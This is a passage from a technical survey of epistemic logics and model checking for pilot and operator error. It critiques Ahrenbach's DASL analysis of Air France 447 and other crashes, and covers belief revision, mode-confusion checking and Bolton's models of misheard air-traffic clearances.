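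Ahrenbach reads ⟨a⟩true as "the pilot does a", but by his definitions it is true whenever pre(a) is, that is, whenever she is able to do a. Taken literally, even the weaker axiom means that a pilot believes every action open to her is safe. If one action is safe only in the protected mode and another only in the unprotected mode, and she could do either, her beliefs contradict each other. A modeller can avoid this by including the pilot's decision in the precondition. For pulling up, pre(a) would then mean that the controls work and she has decided to pull up.

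Even with both repairs, the axiom does not describe all pilots. It implies that a pilot who knows an action is unsafe never does it:

K¬preₛ(a) → ¬⟨a⟩true.

A pilot who knows that the protection is off may still accidentally move the stick with her sleeve. A computer using DASL would wrongly infer that she did not know the mode, and might fill her display with a fact she already knew. It would draw the same false conclusion about a pilot who knowingly descends below the permitted altitude to look for the runway.

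Emergencies are harder still. If every available action is unsafe, including leaving the controls alone, DASL implies that a pilot who knows this cannot do anything. We could take "safe" to mean "safer than the alternatives", but the safety precondition would then have to compare actions. In the version of DASL that Ahrenbach wrote for Coq, a program for checking proofs, each safety precondition is instead a fixed combination of a mode and instrument readings.

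The axiom is therefore best treated as a default assumption. An unsafe input is evidence that the pilot has a false belief, but the evidence is weaker the more often pilots slip, break rules or run out of safe options.

### The static logic in a theorem prover

Alves and colleagues wrote their report for NASA as part of a project by Honeywell and SRI International on aircraft with smaller crews. In an appendix, they rebuilt the static logic in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

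The static logic has no event models, so an action Q and its safety condition P are both ordinary formulas. S(P, Q) is true at a world if P is true there and Q is true at some world that a separate safety relation connects to it. The logic's version of the rationality axiom is

Q → B S(P, Q),

and with EP2 it yields the theorem Q → BKP, which says that if the pilot does Q, she believes she knows that P holds. PVS accepted the proofs, including the one about Air India Flight 855, whose captain banked left because his instrument wrongly showed a right bank. The work also uncovered a small error in the original, where Ahrenbach and Goodloe claim that certain formulas are true in every world when they are true only in the actual one.

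Alves and colleagues were still not convinced, because nothing in the axioms connects P with Q. They point out that the proof about the captain would work equally well if P were "today is Christmas Day", as long as the crash happened on another date. Under the logic, his lack of negative introspection about the date would then be the cause of the crash.

The defect is more serious than they say, because it makes the axioms as written in PVS inconsistent. P and Q can be any formulas, so we can choose a contradiction for P and a tautology for Q. The axiom then implies that the pilot believes a contradiction, which D rules out. Every statement therefore follows from the axioms, including the negation of each accident result, so the fact that PVS accepted the proofs is no evidence for the logic.

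The problem may come partly from the transcription. Alves and colleagues left out several definitions that fill three columns of the original article, because the axioms did not use them. DASL avoids this problem because the function preₛ assigns a specific condition to each action.

Alves and colleagues also object to the way the logic explains accidents. Ahrenbach and Goodloe leave out negative introspection and then attribute four crashes to its absence, which Alves and colleagues say "looks contrived, to say the least". They prefer a simpler explanation, that the captain had a false belief, and prove in PVS that the logic supports it. The two explanations are equivalent in DASL, as shown above, so this part of the dispute is about which wording is clearer. The false-belief wording is clearer because the first step of the accident proof already establishes the false belief without using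 the knowledge operator.

The same equivalence brings the two sides' remedies closer together. Ahrenbach proposes two safety properties for a cockpit:

- Safety negative introspection: ¬preₛ(a) → K¬K preₛ(a). If an action is unsafe, the pilot knows that she does not know it to be safe.
- Unsafety delivery: ¬preₛ(a) → K¬preₛ(a). If an action is unsafe, the pilot knows that it is unsafe.

Unsafety delivery is the stronger of the two properties. A pilot who knows that she cannot tell which mode is active has the first property but not unsafety delivery. Alves and colleagues recommend that automation remove the source of a false belief, or challenge the action itself, instead of trying to improve negative introspection. But in DASL the first property is just that the pilot does not believe an unsafe action is safe, so a computer that removes her false belief achieves it.

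Another of their objections is stronger. They argue that in two of the four crashes the pilots knew their instruments were faulty but could not fly safely without the missing data. If so, these pilots had no safe options left, and the rationality axiom attributes beliefs to them that they did not have.

Alves and colleagues accept that models of both knowledge and belief could be useful, but they see little point in nesting one inside the other. Since a pilot can truly know very little about an aircraft, they ask why the logic should represent her as believing she knows something rather than simply believing it. They sketch an alternative that represents beliefs as variables in a model of the aircraft and pilot. They call both approaches preliminary and do not recommend adopting or rejecting either one. Ahrenbach and Goodloe do not seem to have published a reply. Ahrenbach's December 2018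 version of the DASL paper, posted seven months after the report, does not mention it.

### After the warning

Ahrenbach wants an onboard computer to use DASL during flight. When the pilot makes an unsafe input, the computer would infer what she has missed and show it to her. The logic therefore has to describe what happens when a pilot with a false belief receives a true warning, but its update rule fails in that case.

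Suppose the computer announces that the protected mode is off, and the pilot hears and accepts this. In the two-world model, the announcement deletes *on* and leaves *off*. Her only belief link led to *on*, so she now has none. She knows that the mode is off but, in violation of D, also believes every formula, including that the mode is on.

After the warning, she also still believes that pulling up is safe, because she believes everything. The rationality axiom therefore no longer rules out her pulling up, even though she now knows that it is unsafe. The proof that a pilot never does what she knows to be unsafe depends on D, so it no longer applies.

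This is the defect of product update that van Eijck described, but here a true message to a pilot with a false belief is enough to cause it. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) gives an everyday example. Alice believes she locked her office, and Bob tells her the door is open. She trusts him, but under the standard update she ends up believing both that it is open and that it is not.

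The usual repair is to rank the worlds by how plausible the agent finds them. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds that remain. Our pilot ranks *on* above *off*. When the warning deletes *on*, *off* becomes the most plausible world left, and she believes that the mode is off.

This repair fits DASL well, though Ahrenbach does not consider it. In the repaired version, the pilot knows φ at a world when φ is true there and at every world she finds at least as plausible. For the ranking just described, this definition produces exactly the links in the two-world table. For one pilot and any finite ranking, T, the belief axioms and EP1 to EP3 all hold. They still hold after any true announcement, because the announcement never removes the actual world and some remaining world must be the most plausible. The only change to DASL's update is that belief links come from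 the new ranking instead of the old belief links.

A ranking can also represent a warning that the pilot does not fully trust. Both worlds remain, but *off* moves above *on*. In Belardinelli and Zhang's version of the update, the plausibility of the new event takes priority, and the old ranking only breaks ties. The pilot now believes that the mode is off, but a later message can reverse the order.

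A less definite alert might indicate only that the mode may have changed. The pilot should then stop believing that the protection is on, without concluding that it is off. Belardinelli and Zhang argue that rankings cannot model such hedged announcements properly, so they return to ordinary Kripke models and add a different operation. If an agent believes φ, the announcement that φ might be false adds worlds where φ is false to those she takes seriously. Otherwise, nothing changes. They show that this operation has only some of the standard properties of giving up a belief, and that under certain conditions it fails to remove the belief.

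Their logic covers belief but not knowledge, so using it in DASL takes an extra step. In the two-world model, the hedged warning adds belief links from both worlds to *off*. EP1 requires these to be knowledge links too, so the missing knowledge link from *on* to *off* must be added. Each world is then accessible from the other. The pilot neither believes nor disbelieves that the protection is on, and she knows that she does not know. After the hedged warning, she has the first of Ahrenbach's safety properties but not the second. This is enough to stop her from pulling up under the rationality axiom, because she no longer believes that doing so is safe.

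Correcting one pilot's false belief should not disrupt what the other pilot believes. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, say there is still no established theory of how to update a shared Kripke model when an event reveals a false belief. They take the standard requirements for revising a single agent's beliefs and adapt them to several agents. One requirement is that an agent who accepts a consistent new belief ends up with consistent beliefs, and another is that nobody else's beliefs become inconsistent as a result.

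They define a simple operation that meets all their requirements for a single revision. If the new belief is compatible with what the agent already believes, the operation adds it. If not, it starts from a model in which nobody believes anything except logical truths, and then adds the new belief. So if the captain believes the protected mode is on and then learns that it is off, she loses all her other beliefs about the flight, such as the altitude and the heading. The first officer, who may not have heard the warning, loses them too.

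A false alarm causes further trouble. Suppose the captain has no opinion about the mode, and the computer tells her that it is off, then corrects this to on. The correction contradicts the first message, so both pilots lose their other beliefs. They would have kept them if she had received only the second message. Thielscher and Son call the operation "very drastic" and develop a more refined one based on event models, but they describe difficulties in meeting all their requirements for repeated revisions. Their operations also take only beliefs about facts as input, so they would need a further extension to handle a captain who finds out that she was wrong about what her first officer believes.

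## Air France 447 and two other crashes analysed with the pilot logic

Ahrenbach tests DASL on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. He takes one input a pilot made soon after the autopilot disconnected and derives what the pilot must not have known. His facts come from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. Its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) also discusses why the pilot may have acted as he did, so we can compare the investigators' explanation with Ahrenbach's.

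### The minute after the autopilot disconnected

At 2:10 UTC, about three hours and forty minutes after takeoff, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. (Ahrenbach mistakes the clock time for the time since takeoff, but this does not affect his argument.) The captain was resting, the copilot in the right seat was flying, and his colleague in the left seat was monitoring.

The A330 calculates its airspeed from air pressure measured by three Pitot probes. Ice crystals probably blocked them. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight control computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law 2". These control laws, which Ahrenbach treats as the aircraft's modes, determine how the aircraft responds to the pilots' sidesticks. In normal law, the computers prevent a stall by limiting the angle at which the wings meet the air. In alternate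 law 2, the pilots have a stall warning but no such limit.

The pilot said "I have the controls" and moved his stick back and to the left. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the stall warning sounded briefly. At 2:10:16 his colleague said "we've lost the speeds" and then "alternate law protections". The pilot pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. Neither copilot ever mentioned the warning. The pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled, and hit the sea at 2:14:28.

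The pilot had safer options. In a simulation for BEA without his inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled left, but its pitch and altitude changed only slightly. Airbus also had a memorised procedure for unreliable airspeed, with pitch and thrust settings that keep the aircraft within safe limits. Alves and colleagues' objection about pilots with no safe option left therefore does not apply to this input.

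### Turning the flight into formulas

In the Coq version of DASL, the agents are the pilot, the copilot and the autopilot. A pilot can make twelve inputs, such as a gentle or a hard nose-up input, and the aircraft has three modes: normal, alternate 1 and alternate 2. Instruments show continuous values, so Ahrenbach divides them into ranges. One range might cover a nose-up pitch from 0 to 10 degrees, and the next from 11 to 20. Airspeed has one range for cruise, three for too slow and three for too fast. Many instruments have a left, a middle and a right version, so each reading is also labelled with its position.

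He then describes the aircraft's state at 2:10 and the state in which a hard nose-up input would be safe:

| | State at 2:10 in the encoding | State required for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Alternate 2 | Normal |
| Left airspeed | Very slow | Cruise |
| Middle airspeed | Very slow | Cruise |
| Right airspeed | Cruise | Cruise |

The safety precondition is the whole right-hand column, so a single mismatch makes it false.

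The table's entry for the right-hand airspeed is wrong. The flight recorder did not store this airspeed, and because the readings disagreed, Ahrenbach assumes that it stayed correct. The BEA reconstructed it from other data and found that the right-hand probe had frozen at almost the same moment as the others. The right display was wrong for up to 61 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for the left one. The proof still holds because the mode alone makes the precondition false.

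A more important limitation is that the formulas describe only the instrument readings, not the aircraft's actual speed. If all three probes failed in the same way and showed a normal cruise speed, the speed part of the precondition would be true even if the aircraft was about to stall. The list of readings also contains no stall warning. Ahrenbach acknowledges that the case study is overly simplified. A full version would need a formula for every action and every possible reading, which he would take from a flight safety manual.

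### From the input to the missing knowledge

Let s be the safety precondition and "up" the hard nose-up input. The proof has five lines:

1. ¬s. The mode is alternate 2, so the precondition is false.
2. ⟨up⟩true. The pilot makes the input.
3. ¬Ks. He does not know that the precondition holds, because by T nobody knows anything false.
4. Bs. He believes that the precondition holds, because by the rationality axiom PR he acts only if he believes the action is safe.
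5. ¬K¬Ks. He does not know that he doesn't know it, because by EP2, D and EP1, as shown earlier, a pilot who believes something never knows that he doesn't know it.

Lines 3 and 5 show that the pilot did not know that the action was safe, and did not know that he did not know this.

Only the first two lines contain facts about the flight. Line 4 infers the pilot's belief from the second. Since s is the whole column of the table, this belief includes both that the mode was normal and that all three displays showed cruise speed. But around the time his colleague said that they had lost the speeds, the pilot said "we haven't got a good display of speed", and he kept pulling the nose up after that. If we apply the proof to those later inputs, it implies that he believed all three speed readings were normal just after he had reported a problem with them.

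A modeller could avoid this by applying the proof only to the first input, a few seconds earlier, or by removing the airspeeds from the precondition, which would leave only a false belief about the mode. The logic gives no reason to prefer either precondition, although the choice determines which beliefs the analysis attributes to the pilot.

### What Coq checked

A proof assistant such as Coq is a program that checks whether each step of a proof entered by a person follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier steps. Ahrenbach proved two theorems this way. One covers the input on Air France 447. The other is the general result that any pilot who performs an action whose safety precondition is false lacks negative introspection about that precondition.

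He typed in everything that connects these theorems to real pilots. The instrument readings and the nose-up input are premises of the first theorem, the safety precondition is part of his definition of the action, and the axioms for knowledge and belief are part of his definition of a theorem. He also entered many ordinary laws of logic as assumptions instead of proving them, such as the rule that a proof of "p and q" gives a proof of p. These laws are harmless if he copied them correctly, but Coq cannot check that.

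Coq therefore confirmed that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but it could not confirm that pilots only do what they believe is safe, or that the right-hand speed display was working. A successful check also does not show that the assumptions are consistent, as the static logic in PVS demonstrated. The listing in Ahrenbach's paper omits the Coq rules for actions, so readers cannot tell whether he entered the full rationality axiom or the weaker version that avoids its contradictions.

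### The two safety properties

The general theorem led Ahrenbach to the two safety properties introduced with DASL. When an action's safety precondition s is false, safety negative introspection requires the pilot to know that she does not know that s is true, and unsafety delivery requires her to know that s is false.

Unsafety delivery implies safety negative introspection, and the proof needs only axiom T. By T, if s is false, the pilot does not know s, so ¬s → ¬Ks is a theorem. In DASL, pilots know every theorem and everything that follows from what they know. A pilot who knows ¬s therefore also knows ¬Ks. Ahrenbach's proof is longer and uses belief as an intermediate step. Its move from believing ¬s to knowing that one believes it needs EP3, although he justifies that move by a general property of knowledge.

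To show that the reverse does not hold, he uses a model with two worlds that the pilot cannot tell apart. In the actual world s is false, and in the other it is true. She does not know s in either world, so she knows that she does not know it. But she does not know that s is false, since she cannot rule out the world where it is true. Ahrenbach specifies only the knowledge links. If we add a belief link wherever there is a knowledge link, the model also satisfies DASL's axioms for belief.

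Both properties are about what the pilot knows, so engineers cannot verify them by inspecting the display. On Air France 447, the central message screen reported the change to alternate law, and the pilot's colleague read it out. In Moses and Shamo's terms, the pilot's local state was therefore different from the one he would have had in normal law. The Therac-25 operator's screen, by contrast, was the same whether or not the machine had missed her edit. The two accidents need different remedies for this reason, even if both people held a false belief.

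The computers detected that the speed measurements were unreliable, but the crew received no message about this. They saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of mode. BEA lists the lack of a message among the factors behind the accident. Ahrenbach cites BEA's criticism of unclear displays in support of his result, but his theorem is named after the mode, and the criticism was mainly about the missing explanation for the speeds.

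### Other explanations for the nose-up inputs

According to Ahrenbach, "the only explanation" for the pilot's aggressive inputs is that he mistakenly believed the aircraft was in normal law, but the BEA considered many other explanations.

The pilot's first input may have been a reaction to the aircraft's movements. The nose had dropped by about two degrees just before the autopilot disconnected. The blocked probes also made the altitude on his display fall by about 300 feet, so he may have wanted to return to his cruising level. The investigators attribute the size of the input to surprise and to a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

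The investigators found it harder to explain why the pilot continued. He may have concentrated on keeping the wings level, or on the messages, and paid too little attention to the climb. He had wanted to climb before the autopilot disconnected, and may have gone ahead with that plan more or less consciously. The turbulence may also have made it hard for him to feel the effect of his inputs. The investigators did not decide whether the inputs were deliberate.

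He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. The message screen displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, and training had taught pilots to fear overspeed. He later said "I have the impression we have speed" and reduced the thrust to idle. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show where to point the nose, may have misled him too. The bars disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes indicated a climb.

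BEA's list also includes a version of Ahrenbach's explanation. The pilot may not have been fully aware of the change to alternate law or of what it meant, and may have relied on the common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

DASL excludes most of the alternatives before any evidence comes in. An accidental input contradicts the rationality axiom. A pilot who pulls up because he fears overspeed believes that he is acting safely, but he could believe this while knowing that the aircraft is in alternate law. DASL cannot represent this pilot because it assumes that he defines a safe action the way the modeller did, from the manual. Under that assumption, if he believes that pulling up is safe, he must believe that the mode is normal.

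At 2:10:16 the pilot's colleague said "alternate law protections". If we model this remark as a public announcement, it became common knowledge that the mode had changed. Under the rationality axiom, the pilot should then have stopped making hard nose-up inputs. (With DASL's own update rule, his beliefs could instead have become inconsistent, as explained earlier.) He did not stop, so either he did not take in the remark or he was not acting as the axiom requires. An event model can represent a remark that one pilot makes and the other misses, but the modeller would have to decide that this is what happened. The investigators left that question open even though they had the voice recording.

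Ahrenbach's conclusion is probably right for the first input. The BEA thinks it likely that neither copilot had yet noticed the change of mode, so the pilot presumably still believed the aircraft was in normal law. But this doesn't show he pulled up because of that belief. If he was startled or trying to regain lost altitude, he might have made the same input whatever he believed about the mode.

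### Copa 201 and Asiana 214

Ahrenbach applies the same reasoning to two other crashes. By his account, Copa Airlines flight 201 left Panama City for Cali in June 1992 with faulty wiring in the captain's attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level. The indicator wrongly showed a left bank, so the captain rolled the aircraft 80 degrees to the right, and it went into a steep dive that killed everyone on board. A backup indicator was working. The investigators believed that the captain had tried to switch his display to it, but that his training was out of date and he instead sent his own faulty readings to the copilot's display.

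In the formal version, the left indicator shows a left bank and the middle one does not. A hard roll to the right is safe only if the middle indicator also shows a left bank. The captain rolled right, so by the rationality axiom he believed that the middle indicator showed a left bank. This fits the account of the crash, since a captain who thought he was looking at the backup's reading would believe this. But the formulas for this proof do not mention the switch that caused the false belief.

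Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of the runway in San Francisco on 6 July 2013, killing three passengers. In Ahrenbach's account, the aircraft was too high on its approach, and the captain selected a flight mode that unexpectedly made it climb. The captain then disconnected the autopilot and reduced the thrust, which also turned off a protection provided by the automatic throttle. When the captain lowered the nose, the aircraft descended too fast. The safety precondition for lowering the nose would presumably require this protection to be on.

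| Flight | Unsafe input | False part of the safety precondition | How the false belief may have arisen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Nose up | The mode is normal | The pilot missed a change that the computers made |
| Copa 201 | Roll right | The backup indicator shows a left bank | A switch did not do what the captain expected |
| Asiana 214 | Nose down | The throttle protection is on | The captain's own action turned it off |

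Judging by the last column, each crash called for a different remedy. A clearer mode display might have helped on Air France 447, while the Copa captain needed a better switch or up-to-date training. On Asiana 214, the captain needed to know that reducing the thrust would turn off the protection. Yet DASL gives the same diagnosis for all three, that the pilot lacked negative introspection. *Formal Analysis of Pilot Error with Agent Safety Logic*, the earlier paper on the static logic, likewise puts several accidents into one class of knowledge failure. By the general theorem, every unsafe action belongs to this class, so putting an accident in it adds nothing to the finding that the action was unsafe.

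Accident investigators compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise to find causes. BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs. It also compared the crew with those in seventeen similar events, who rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed and often doubted the stall warning. This comparison indicated that the problem was partly in training and warnings common to many crews. The accident proofs in DASL cover one action at a time and contain no such comparison.

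### A monitor that dims the other displays

Ahrenbach wants to base an onboard monitor on DASL. If a pilot made an unsafe input, the monitor would infer which readings the pilot had missed, then dim or remove everything not critical to safety until the pilot corrected the input. The aim is to direct the pilot's attention without adding another message. He wrote that a prototype was under construction but reported no results from it, and it is unclear whether anyone finished or tested one.

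The events on Air France 447 support his concern about overload. Messages replaced one another quickly on the central screen, and reading them took attention the crew needed for flying. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning.

The monitor would not need a logic of knowledge to decide what to show, though. In DASL, a pilot who acts unsafely believes every part of the safety precondition that is false. The readings she has missed are therefore those that differ from the required ones, and a computer can find them by comparing two columns of a table. The operators for knowledge and belief add an interpretation of this list but do not change its contents.

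Dimming the rest could also hide something the crew needs. The precondition for the nose-up input contains only the mode and the three airspeeds. A monitor that followed this encoding literally would have kept the false airspeeds bright and could have dimmed the altitude display, from which the colleague presumably noticed that they were climbing. To prevent this, designers would have to decide in advance which readings matter in each emergency, including those in which the instruments are wrong.

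Ahrenbach treats a corrected input as a sign that the pilot has become aware of the problem. But on Air France 447, the pilot lowered the nose when his colleague told him to and soon pulled it up again. A monitor that restored the displays as soon as he complied would have done so too early. DASL does not support inferring awareness from a correction either, because a pilot's safe action implies only that she believes the action is safe, possibly for the wrong reasons.

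He also suggests that when the two copilots made conflicting inputs, the computer could have inferred that neither was aware of what the other was doing. This is plausible on an A330, where one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving his stick. But at 2:11:37 the pilot's colleague announced that he was taking over, and the pilot took back control almost at once, for reasons that BEA could not explain. Later, when both were moving their sticks, the pilot said "go ahead you have the controls", so he had evidently noticed his colleague's inputs. Conflicting inputs can therefore also come from pilots who disagree. A signal that both sticks are in use would help pilots who are unaware of each other's inputs, but pilots who disagree would still have to settle who is flying.

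## Model checking and simulation of operators, automation and their messages

The analyses of the Therac-25 and Air France 447 start from failures that investigators had already found. To find failures before an accident, engineers can build a model of the system and use a model checker, a program that checks whether any state the model can reach violates a stated property.

The engineer describes the system as a state machine, which consists of variables, their starting values and rules for how they may change. A state is one combination of values. The model checker starts from the initial state, applies every rule that can apply, and does the same with each new state until no new ones appear. A typical property has the form G φ, meaning that φ is always true. If φ is false in some reachable state, the checker prints a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads there. Otherwise, the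 property holds in the model, even for combinations of events that nobody thought of. It may still fail in the real system if the model leaves something out.

### The operator as a second machine

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes both the automation and the operator's mental model of it as state machines. A model checker runs the two together and looks for a sequence of events after which they no longer match. Rushby applied a checker called Murphi to the example of the MD-88 airliner's autopilot. A pilot could unintentionally cancel the autopilot's automatic levelling-off at a chosen altitude, a surprise known as "kill the capture".

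An invented, much simplified autopilot illustrates how the search works. It begins in *armed climb*, a mode in which it will level off at the chosen altitude.

| Event | What the autopilot does | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot turns the climb-rate wheel during *armed climb* | Stays in *armed climb* at the new rate | The aircraft will level off |
| The aircraft comes near the chosen altitude | Changes to *levelling off* | The aircraft will level off |
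| The pilot turns the wheel during *levelling off* | Changes to *plain climb*, which has no altitude limit | The aircraft will level off |

The property to check is

G (the pilot expects the aircraft to level off → the autopilot is not in *plain climb*).

The checker finds a two-step counterexample in which the aircraft comes near the chosen altitude and the pilot then turns the wheel. She may have turned it many times before without trouble, because turning it cancels the levelling-off only during the last part of the climb.

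Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, also take the display into account. They first establish which differences between the machine's states matter for the user's task. They then run the machine alongside a model of the user that responds only to her actions and the display. The design fails if this model can indicate one kind of state while the machine is in another.

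Suppose our autopilot's display shows only that the aircraft is climbing. The pilot then can't tell whether she turned the wheel just before or just after the levelling-off began, so she can't keep track of the autopilot, however accurate her mental model is. If the display names the current mode, she can keep track, but only if she has learned the last row of the table. The Therac-25 analysis found the same two kinds of gap, with missing information before the first beam and a missing rule before the second.

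Neither method needs the modal operator K. This makes the models easier to build and allows the human operator's beliefs about the machine to be false, whereas knowledge must be true. But checking one mental model covers only operators who have that model. To find out whether any operator could keep track of the machine's state, the checker has to consider every state compatible with what the operator has seen, as in the possible-worlds definition of knowledge.

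### A pilot whose beliefs are variables

Alves and colleagues used this kind of model for their alternative to the pilot logic. They wrote a deliberately trivial version of the Air France 447 accident for SAL, a model checker from SRI International. One state machine represents the aircraft and another the pilot. The pilot's beliefs about the autopilot and the stall protection are ordinary variables, which may differ from the real values.

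When the pilot notices that the autopilot is off, the belief that the protection is on may either stay or disappear. The model allows both. A rule labelled "whoops" then makes the pilot pull back if three conditions hold: the instruments conflict, the pilot believes that the autopilot is off, and the pilot believes that the protection is on. A third machine, the observer, marks runs in which the pilot's beliefs about the protection become inconsistent, so that the checker can disregard them. The property is that the aircraft never stalls in the remaining runs. SAL found a counterexample with four steps:

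| Step | Aircraft | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The speed probes block, and the autopilot and stall protection switch off | Notices nothing |
| 2 | The instruments conflict | Notices that the autopilot is off, but still believes the protection is on |
| 3 | No change | Pulls the stick back |
| 4 | Stalls | Now believes the protection is off |

The pilot realises the mistake in the same step in which the aircraft stalls. Alves and colleagues find such scenarios easy to interpret, and this one is. But they wrote the dangerous reaction into the model, so the result mainly shows that the method works.

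Two details of the model would matter more if engineers used it to test a remedy. No rule moves the stick forward again, so a pilot who realises the mistake in time cannot correct it. Alves and colleagues introduced the observer to enforce axiom D, but it is stricter than the axiom. Axiom D only rules out a pilot who believes both that the protection is on and that it is off, while the observer also rules out a pilot who believes neither. The analysis would therefore omit cases where a warning left the pilot unsure about the protection, although that doubt might be enough to prevent the pull.

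The belief variables also need not depend on what the display shows. The modeller decides when a belief changes, and the checker cannot test whether the pilot's information justified the change. Each nested belief, such as what one pilot believes about the other's beliefs, would need another variable with its own rules. Alves and colleagues say they do not need nested beliefs, which is reasonable for a model with one pilot but less so for a crew whose members have to notice each other's mistakes.

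### Checkers with a knowledge operator

Other model checkers calculate knowledge from the model. MCMAS works on interpreted systems, which are the systems of runs and local states described earlier with a valuation added. The user lists each agent's possible local states, the actions available in each state, and how the local states change. The program finds the reachable global states and works out from them what each agent knows.

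Such a checker can test Ahrenbach's property of unsafety delivery directly:

G (the protection is off → K_pilot (the protection is off)).

If the property fails, there are two reachable states in which the pilot has the same information but the protection is on in only one of them. Moses and Shamo's test of the Therac-25 screen looks for the same kind of pair, so a program could run that test. On Air France 447, however, the message screen showed the change of mode. If the pilot's local state includes everything on the screen, the property holds and the checker finds nothing wrong. To represent a pilot who misses the message, the modeller has to include in the local state only what the pilot notices.

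SMCDEL, a checker for dynamic epistemic logic, avoids listing the worlds one by one. It represents a model by a set of true-or-false variables, a formula that says which combinations are possible, and a list of the variables each agent observes. For the cooling pump, let p mean that the pump has stopped, l that the operator is looking at the panel, and s that she sees the warning light on. The possible combinations are those that satisfy

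s ↔ (p ∧ l).

The operator observes l and s, and the machine observes p. The program works out whether the operator knows p by keeping l and s fixed and trying both values of p. She knows p if p is true in every case that satisfies the formula. This happens exactly when s is true, so Kₒ p reduces to s. To work out Kₘ Kₒ p, the program keeps p fixed and checks whether s is true for every permitted combination of l and s. It is not, because l and s can both be false whatever the value of p. The machine therefore never knows that the operator knows p, as in the four-world model.

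In a larger system, thirty variables can describe more than a billion worlds, but the formula that defines them may be short. A public announcement only adds another condition to that formula.

Knowledge calculated in this way is all or nothing. *Model Checking Degrees of Belief in a System of Agents* (Primiero, Raimondi and Rungta, 2014) instead derives a degree of belief from the reachable states. If an agent's local state is compatible with ten states and φ is true in nine of them, the agent believes φ to degree 0.9. The modeller doesn't have to supply probabilities, but the degree depends on how finely the modeller divides the states. Splitting the state where φ is false into three kinds of failure lowers the degree to 9/12, or 0.75, even with no new information for the agent.

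The case study is again Air France 447. According to Wang and Pinto's *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), the model reproduced the investigators' conclusion that just before the crash the pilots did not believe any of the signals on the cockpit display. Wang and Pinto attribute this conclusion to the American NTSB, but the French BEA led the investigation. In Ahrenbach's proof, the pilot believes that the displays show normal speeds. The two results concern different moments of the flight, but a pilot who distrusts every display needs different help from one who trusts a false reading.

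This model and the pilot logic are the only two epistemic analyses of operators that Wang and Pinto describe, and both concern the same accident. They call the literature on operators' knowledge and belief very limited and suggest several reasons: domain experts lack intuitive modelling tools, few efficient model checkers handle both time and knowledge, and logical omniscience makes the agents unlike people. Farestam and Gurov's 2025 alarm clock example puts a human and an AI assistant into one epistemic model, but it treats both as perfect reasoners.

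### Misheard clearances

The proofs about unreliable messages concern lost messages, but a radio message may also arrive with the wrong content. In *Model Checking Human–Human Communication Protocols Using Task Models and Miscommunication Generation*, Bolton (2015) tested procedures in which an air traffic controller gives a new heading to two pilots, one who flies the aircraft and one who monitors and handles the radio.

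Bolton's program translates a description of everyone's tasks into a SAL model and adds possible errors automatically. In any communication, the speaker may say the wrong thing, and each listener may hear something different from what the speaker said. All the errors in one communication count as a single miscommunication, and the analyst sets the maximum number of miscommunications per run. The main property is that once the pilots finish changing the heading, the selected heading is the one the controller intended. Bolton also checked that the procedure always finishes, because a procedure that never finished would satisfy the main property whatever heading was selected.

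In protocol 1, the monitoring pilot reads the heading back, and the controller repeats it until the readback is right. The flying pilot then dials it in, and the monitoring pilot reads the dialled value aloud. This procedure fails if only the flying pilot mishears the controller. The monitoring pilot reads back the right heading, so the controller is satisfied. The flying pilot then dials the wrong heading, and when the monitoring pilot reads it aloud, it matches what the flying pilot thought the controller had said.

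Both pilots had enough information to notice this error. The flying pilot had heard a different heading in the readback, and the monitoring pilot had read out a heading that differed from the one the controller gave. But the protocol does not require either of them to compare the headings. Real pilots might well do so anyway, so the counterexample shows a weakness in the written procedure and does not predict what a crew would do.

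In protocol 2, the pilots dial the heading first and compare it with what each of them heard. They then read the dialled value back to the controller, or ask for a repeat if they disagree. Protocol 3 adds a final confirmation from the controller and lets the pilots settle disagreements between themselves.

| Protocol | Radio messages if all goes well | Miscommunications needed for failure | States visited when the check failed |
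|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 75,450 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 131,614 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 262,423 |

When protocol 2 fails, both pilots mishear the heading in the same way, and then the controller mishears their wrong readback as the right one. This time nobody can detect the error, because the pilots' local states are the same as if the controller had wanted the other heading, and the controller's is the same as if all had gone well.

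The same reasoning implies, though Bolton does not say so, that a protocol whose smooth runs always contain n radio messages cannot withstand n miscommunications. If errors can corrupt all n messages, the pilots can hear exactly what they would have heard with a different clearance, while the controller hears only what she expects. Protocols 2 and 3 withstand n − 1 miscommunications, so they are as robust as their number of messages allows. To do better, designers would need either more messages, which take up radio time, or a channel on which errors are rarer, such as written data messages.

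The model has no probabilities, so it treats all errors as equally possible. In practice, a controller who expects the right heading may be quite likely to hear it. If so, the two errors that defeat protocol 2 would occur together more often than a count of errors suggests.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of the Überlingen collision in 2002, a controller in Zurich noticed late that a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS issued one to descend. The rules gave TCAS priority, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and both aircraft were descending when they collided.

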